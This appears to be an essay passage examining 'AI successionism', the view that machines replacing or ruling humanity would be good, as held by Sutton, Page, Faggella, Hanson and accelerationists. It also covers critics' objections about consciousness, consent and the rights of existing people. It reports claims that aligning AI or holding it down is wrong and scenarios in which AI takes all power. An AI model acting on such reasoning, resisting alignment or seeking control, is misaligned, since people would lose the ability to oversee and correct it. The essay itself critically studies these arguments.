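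Moravec also wrongly predicted the order in which machines would gain abilities. He noticed in 1994 that computers played chess at grandmaster level but no robot could pick up the pieces as well as an average person. He thought this was because our ancestors had practised seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand. He concluded that the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from building robots and adding abilities in roughly the order animals had evolved them. Instead, developers trained models on text, and AI proved famous theorems while general-purpose household robots were still a novelty. This affects the succession forecast because machines that cannot maintain power stations and chip factories still depend on people to do it.

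Tipler's far future has fared worst. It required the universe to collapse, which the accelerating expansion makes very unlikely.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be a "much easier road" than AI. So far it has been harder, at least if amplification means changing the brain. Forecasts that humans will merge with AI are hard to assess because "merge" can mean very different things. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that a merge could mean electrodes in our brains or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Quite a few people already meet the second definition, but friendship with a chatbot doesn't make their minds digital.

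The forecast that humans will lose control of machines has the least support, although machines this capable have existed for only a short time. People have delegated a great deal of work to AI agents, but this counts as succession only if people can no longer take the work back.

### Transformed or replaced

Moravec wrote in 1994 that, depending on your point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or would have "transformed itself into something quite new". A transformation, in which people or their children become digital minds, is a different future from a replacement, in which AI that was never human takes over and people die out or live on without power.

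Successionism is the view that machine succession would be good or should be brought about, where "succession" usually means replacement. The statistician Olle Häggström, who has long warned of AI's dangers, and the journalist Sigal Samuel both wrote about it in 2026. By Samuel's definition in Vox, successionists think that AI is our rightful heir and could become morally superior to us, that it is therefore wrong to hold AI down or even to align it with human values, and that we should hand over the world even if we go extinct. Separating these claims is useful to critics, who could accept that a machine might one day be morally better than us and still think it wrong to give the machine everything.

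The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label "AI successionism" obscures a wider wish to replace humanity, because many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism also want a transformation that would end our species. The examples include Altman, who signed up with a company that plans to preserve his brain for uploading, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that digital human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations" but warned that they carry risks.

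Neither man has called for biological humans to disappear, and wanting an option for oneself is different from wanting it imposed on everyone. Torres recognises this by distinguishing a "coexistence view" from a "replacement view", but argues that coexistence could not last because, once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would be useless to them and would take up resources that posthumans could use for something else.

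This is a prediction about what posthumans would want, and it relies on the demand thesis. If posthumans had limited wants, they would have little reason to take the Earth from us. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so they would give up very little by leaving it alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has replied to this kind of reassurance that a billionaire with $170 billion will not give you $77 merely because it is a tiny share of his fortune. He is right that a small sacrifice still needs a motive. Some of the posthumans would have to care about us, which is more likely if they used to be human.

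Whether transformation differs from replacement depends partly on what uploading does to a person. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that an upload would not be you, because software can be duplicated and selves can't. If that is correct, a world of uploads would be one in which beings with our memories had replaced us. On the branching accounts of identity, the uploads would continue our lives in the way that matters. The investor Peter Thiel, who told the New York Times "I'd rather have my body," avoids the problem by wanting radical transformation without becoming software.

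In a third arrangement, machines rule and humans live on comfortably. *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, ends with people willingly giving all power to virtuous AI systems, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). The writer Scott Alexander, who helped to present its plan, wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave us in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The best argument for this arrangement is that humans have often governed badly and a superintelligent ruler who really wanted what was good for us would do better. But people who had given up all power would have no remedy if the ruler changed or they had misjudged it.

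Not everyone who expects machine succession welcomes it. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes an employee of a large AI lab who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but better than everyone dying. He expected machine succession and was resigned to it, so he is a poor example of a successionist. Teslo adds that many people she has met in San Francisco count benevolent AI rule among the better outcomes. Her account is anecdotal, and a proper survey would need separate questions about what people expect, what they would accept and what they want.

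### From "will" to "should"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error and a Turing Award winner, both predicts machine succession and welcomes it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no authority can impose a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will eventually gain the most resources and power.

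Even if all four claims are true, we can't conclude from them whether the result is good. Everyone will die, but that doesn't make it good to be killed this afternoon. Inevitability may excuse us from blame, because nobody can be obliged to prevent what nobody can prevent, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller.

Sutton seems to accept that approving of succession is a further step beyond predicting it. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as something alien and be horrified. His reason for pride is that humans would have begun a new stage in the history of the universe, in which minds deliberately design other minds instead of reproducing. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it could still be a disaster for those who live through it.

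There is also a tension between calling succession inevitable and campaigning for it, since something that needs help may not be inevitable. In a 1989 article quoted by Truthdig, Moravec "cheerfully concludes" that humanity is living through its final hundred years, and offers advice on how to bring the change about. He could answer that our efforts affect when it happens and how well it goes. Vinge, who was not cheerful about the prospect, also thought our efforts matter. He believed competition made superhuman machines unavoidable, but compared us to people who set off an avalanche and have some freedom to choose where it starts. That freedom is a good reason to prepare for machine succession even if you dread it.

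Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to found online in 2022, tries to use physics to show what we should value. Its founding text starts from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself into structures that capture and use more energy. It argues that intelligent civilisations do this very well, so we should go along with the tendency and help them grow, with "no particular allegiance" to biology. The movement makes a better argument on political grounds, that nobody knows enough to plan the future, that free competition has made people much richer, and that any authority strong enough to control AI might abuse its power. Many supporters want faster technology to benefit people and don't want to replace them.

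The political argument deserves an answer, but the physical one fails. A forest fire can release in a day the energy that trees took a century to store, but that is no reason to start one. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a LessWrong post critical of successionism, similarly argues that if defining value as entropy or some formal measure of intelligence implies that a uniform cloud of gas is the best possible universe, we should reject the definition.

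In 2014 Elon Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. But on 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the post terrifying, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. Musk did not say in the post that humans should disappear, and humans could regard a superintelligence's success as their own and still survive, as parents can with a child's success. But a bootloader has a success condition because a programmer wrote it for a purpose, and nobody made humans in order to start something else, so the metaphor assumes what Musk would need to show.

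Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of why such ideas spread. People who build AI and believe that it may end humanity find this hard to reconcile with a good opinion of themselves. They can resolve the conflict by deciding that the risk is small, that it is better for good people to build the machines first, or that humanity's replacement would be no great loss. Ideas that dwell on human cruelty and stupidity make the last conclusion easier to accept. This explanation gives successionists in the industry a reason to examine their own motives, but it does not answer their arguments. It also does not explain why Butler, who had no machines to sell, found machine successors so plausible in 1863.

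### Is a more intelligent being worth more?

Max Tegmark reports in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended machine succession at a party. Page, who has not published a defence himself, argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if we set digital minds free instead of stopping or enslaving them. When Elon Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist", someone who treats other beings as inferior just because they belong to another species.

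Page has a point about prejudice. If a digital mind can suffer, its pain matters whatever the mind is made of. Moravec planned to keep superior thinking machines in "disenfranchised bondage" and build them to enjoy it, which should trouble us more than it troubled him. But opposing prejudice leads to equal consideration, which protects humans too. People who oppose racism don't conclude that one race should make way for another. We can give digital minds rights and still refuse to let them replace us.

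Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, a writer who used to accept the case for replacement and now rejects it, finds part of it hard to dispute. Tegmark divides life into organisms that evolution shapes almost completely, humans who can also learn, and machines that could redesign both their minds and their bodies. Unless humans have souls, Shapiro argues, no law of nature says we must always be superior to machines. This is true, but it concerns ability. The third kind of life could change itself more easily than we can, and a being that changes easily is not thereby better. (Tegmark himself has campaigned for a pause in AI development.)

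The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella argues that a successor to humanity could matter more than we do. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. His argument is that most people think a chimpanzee's life matters more than a worm's because the chimpanzee has a richer mind. To be consistent, they should accept that a mind as far above ours as ours is above a worm's would matter more than we do. He also argues that we should not assume everything of value has already appeared, since nobody would have written music or fallen in love if evolution had stopped at fish.

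The comparison between the chimpanzee and the worm supports ranking some minds above others, but intelligence is a poor basis for the ranking. We do not think a professor's life matters more than a toddler's, or that a brilliant surgeon may take a less intelligent neighbour's home. The chimpanzee probably matters more than the worm because it can feel more, whereas a highly intelligent machine might feel nothing.

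As an extreme case, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagines a society of enormous wealth and technical sophistication, far more complex than anything on Earth today, in which no one is conscious. Bostrom called it "a Disneyland without children", since nobody would be there to enjoy it. If this future has little or no value, then intelligence, wealth and complexity don't make a future good by themselves, and at most they help conscious beings live well.

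This defeats the case for successionism made by those who value intelligence for its own sake. It doesn't defeat Faggella's, because he requires a worthy successor to be conscious and to have what he calls "autopoiesis", the ability to keep evolving and generating new experiences and value. No one can yet tell whether a machine is conscious, so no one who accepts this demanding standard could know that a machine had met it.

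A successionist might reply that the stakes make up for the uncertainty. If a digital future would be a million times better than a human one provided that the machines are conscious, then even a 1% chance of consciousness makes it 10,000 times better on average. But the same reasoning is a strong argument against haste. Suppose the resources of the galaxy will last another billion years, and a century of research would raise the chance of conscious successors from 50% to 51%. The delay would lose one ten-millionth of the future's expected value, while the research would add 2%, about 200,000 times as much. Bostrom made a similar calculation about extinction risk in 2003, and concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

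We can also add better things to the world without removing the old ones. The commenter on *Alignment and Succession* would be delighted if a forest better in every way existed somewhere, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Unless one kind of mind wants the whole galaxy, its billions of planets have room for both.

Finally, a rule that superior minds may replace inferior ones would apply to the successors too. Each generation of machines would have to give way to the next, and any good life could end as soon as someone designed a better one. Vinge mentions an alternative from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed that we treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. Vinge liked the rule but found it hard to explain how a superior being would gain by following it.

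### Are AIs our children?

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues from kinship rather than from a ranking of minds. He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and he insists that future AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one and exists because of it. DNA is only one way to pass on a resemblance. Human evolution has been mainly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years, and AI systems are inheriting nearly all the culture they can absorb.

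Hanson's definition of "descendant" is very broad. It covers a novel that inspires other novels, and even a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction, although he notes that the pebbles soon stop and are not worth much to you. One reader objects that few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way and, more importantly, that Hanson has not shown why we should care about such descendants. People love their children because of instincts and relationships that do not transfer to a machine just because someone calls it a descendant.

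Hanson could reply that people have extended their loyalties before, from the family to the tribe and then to strangers on other continents, and might extend them to AI too, especially if they grow up with it. But he judges which descendants most deserve our indulgence partly by how little they hurt the others, and an AI that crowded out human children would do badly by that standard. His argument is therefore much stronger for AIs that live beside our biological descendants than for AIs that replace them. It also leaves unclear when a descendant becomes a rival, since any AI powerful enough to inherit the world will share it with living humans first.

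### What do we owe the people alive now?

Even if the successors would be conscious, happy and better than us, they do not yet exist, while eight billion people do. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh the interests of possible minds against those of existing people. On the total view, the best future is the one with the most well-being, whoever enjoys it, so a trillion happy digital minds could outweigh everyone now living. On person-affecting views, a future can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and minds that never exist are not deprived of anything. Creating them might be permissible on these views, but it could not justify taking anything from existing people.

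Both views have awkward consequences. The total view could, in principle, require us to let ourselves be killed to make room for a larger or happier population. Simple person-affecting views do not easily account for why it is wrong to create a mind that will only suffer. Most people hold an intermediate view, on which future lives count but existing people have rights that greater total welfare does not override. Successionists who would accept the extinction of unwilling people must either deny those rights or explain why they stop applying when the successors are intelligent enough.

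Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, thinks the law should protect such rights. He told Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that what Page and Sutton want is "playing dice with humanity's future" and should be a crime. Asked what he would ban, he named efforts to build systems that could overpower us and that have "their own self-interest by design". Under such a ban, people could still argue for building a successor.

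Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. The best reason for this is secular. If an AI orders a strike on the wrong building, someone has to be held responsible, and today's AI systems cannot pay compensation with their own money or be deterred by prison. The argument is weaker against a future digital mind that owned property, cared about its freedom and understood what it had done, because such a mind might be as accountable as a person. The Pope's concern would still apply to companies that used its legal status to escape blame.

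The objection about consent is harder to dismiss. Torres claims that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI or digital posthumans to take over, and doubts that they would change their minds if they knew more about the promised paradise. Torres cites no survey, and some people obviously do want it. But an irreversible change to everyone's future needs much more support than a handful of enthusiasts can provide. Altman once told the New Yorker that, if he weren't involved, he would want to know why the people who were should "get to decide what happens to me". Requiring unanimous consent would block almost any technology. It would be more reasonable to require a vote, with some protection for those who lost it.

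The hardest case for critics is a succession with no victims. Suppose nobody dies early, machines look after everyone generously, and people have fewer and fewer children until the last human dies contented at 110. No one has violated anyone's rights. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that people would nevertheless find much of what they do less worthwhile if they knew humanity was about to end, even if they lived out their own lives in full. A cancer researcher or a composer works partly for people not yet born. Conscious machines would not need the medicine, but if they valued its history and still played the music, they might supply some of what was missing.
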